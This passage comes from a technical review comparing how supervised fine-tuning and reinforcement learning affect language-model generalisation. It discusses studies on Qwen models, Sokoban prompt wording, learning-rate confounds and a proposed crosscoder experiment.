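Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Shi and colleagues used. RL on mathematics raised the model's average score on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did worse. SFT came close to RL when it used about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match all the material RL had used, made SFT about as good as RL, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain useful steps. SFT did better than RL when 90% of this material came from an RL-trained copy of the model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

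Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare methods of solving a problem. But some of the gap they started with, between the SFT and RL models, may reflect answer formatting rather than knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the SFT model, trained only on Qwen3-14B's solutions, scored 1.1% and the RL model scored 45.7%. The SFT model's score is far below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the required form.

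Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced a similar failure to the wording of the training prompts. They trained models to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new instructions replaced these with numbers, success fell to almost zero. When they kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old commands, success returned almost to normal. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training. Using random words for the commands in each training example largely solved this. Combined with written-out reasoning, which helped on harder puzzles, this change let SFT match or surpass RL on Sokoban and on an arithmetic card game.

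In both studies, however, an RL-trained model had written at least some of the solutions used for SFT. RL both finds good solutions and adjusts the weights. The results show that SFT can adjust the weights instead once RL has found the solutions, but not that SFT could do without RL altogether.

### What the internal differences can be attributed to

If SFT generalises well under some conditions and badly under others, a difference between one SFT model and one RL model is not necessarily due to the method. The learning rate alone could produce the pattern that Shi and colleagues found, because larger steps move a model further from its base and leave it with more features that the base does not share. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar finding, that RL preserved the structure of the weight matrices better than SFT did. The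 learning rate could explain that difference too, unless both methods used the same rate.

The source of the training text is another possible explanation. SFT on a stronger model's solutions trains the model to produce unfamiliar wording, which may require new features even if the reasoning stays the same. RL only reweights what the model already writes. *TMS* (2026) attributes the side effects of SFT to solutions that stay fixed while the model changes. In its example, 500 steps of SFT raised mathematics accuracy from 48.1% to 52.5% and lowered accuracy on a science test from 66.9% to 59.1%. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the ordinary SFT objective but changes the training text to resemble the model's own output. If this prevents forgetting, the text RL models learn from protects them more than the reward does.

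Training several SFT models from one base would separate these explanations. The models could differ in learning rate, number of epochs and source of solutions. An RL model and a few repeats with new seeds would serve as comparisons, and a single crosscoder could describe all the models. The repeats are needed because two SFT runs that differ only in their seeds may also each have features that the other lacks. If SFT on the RL model's own solutions, at the RL learning rate, produced as few new features as RL, the training method would have little to do with the difference. If it produced many, and the model still did as well as the RL model on other subjects, a large number of new features would no longer count as a sign of poor generalisation.
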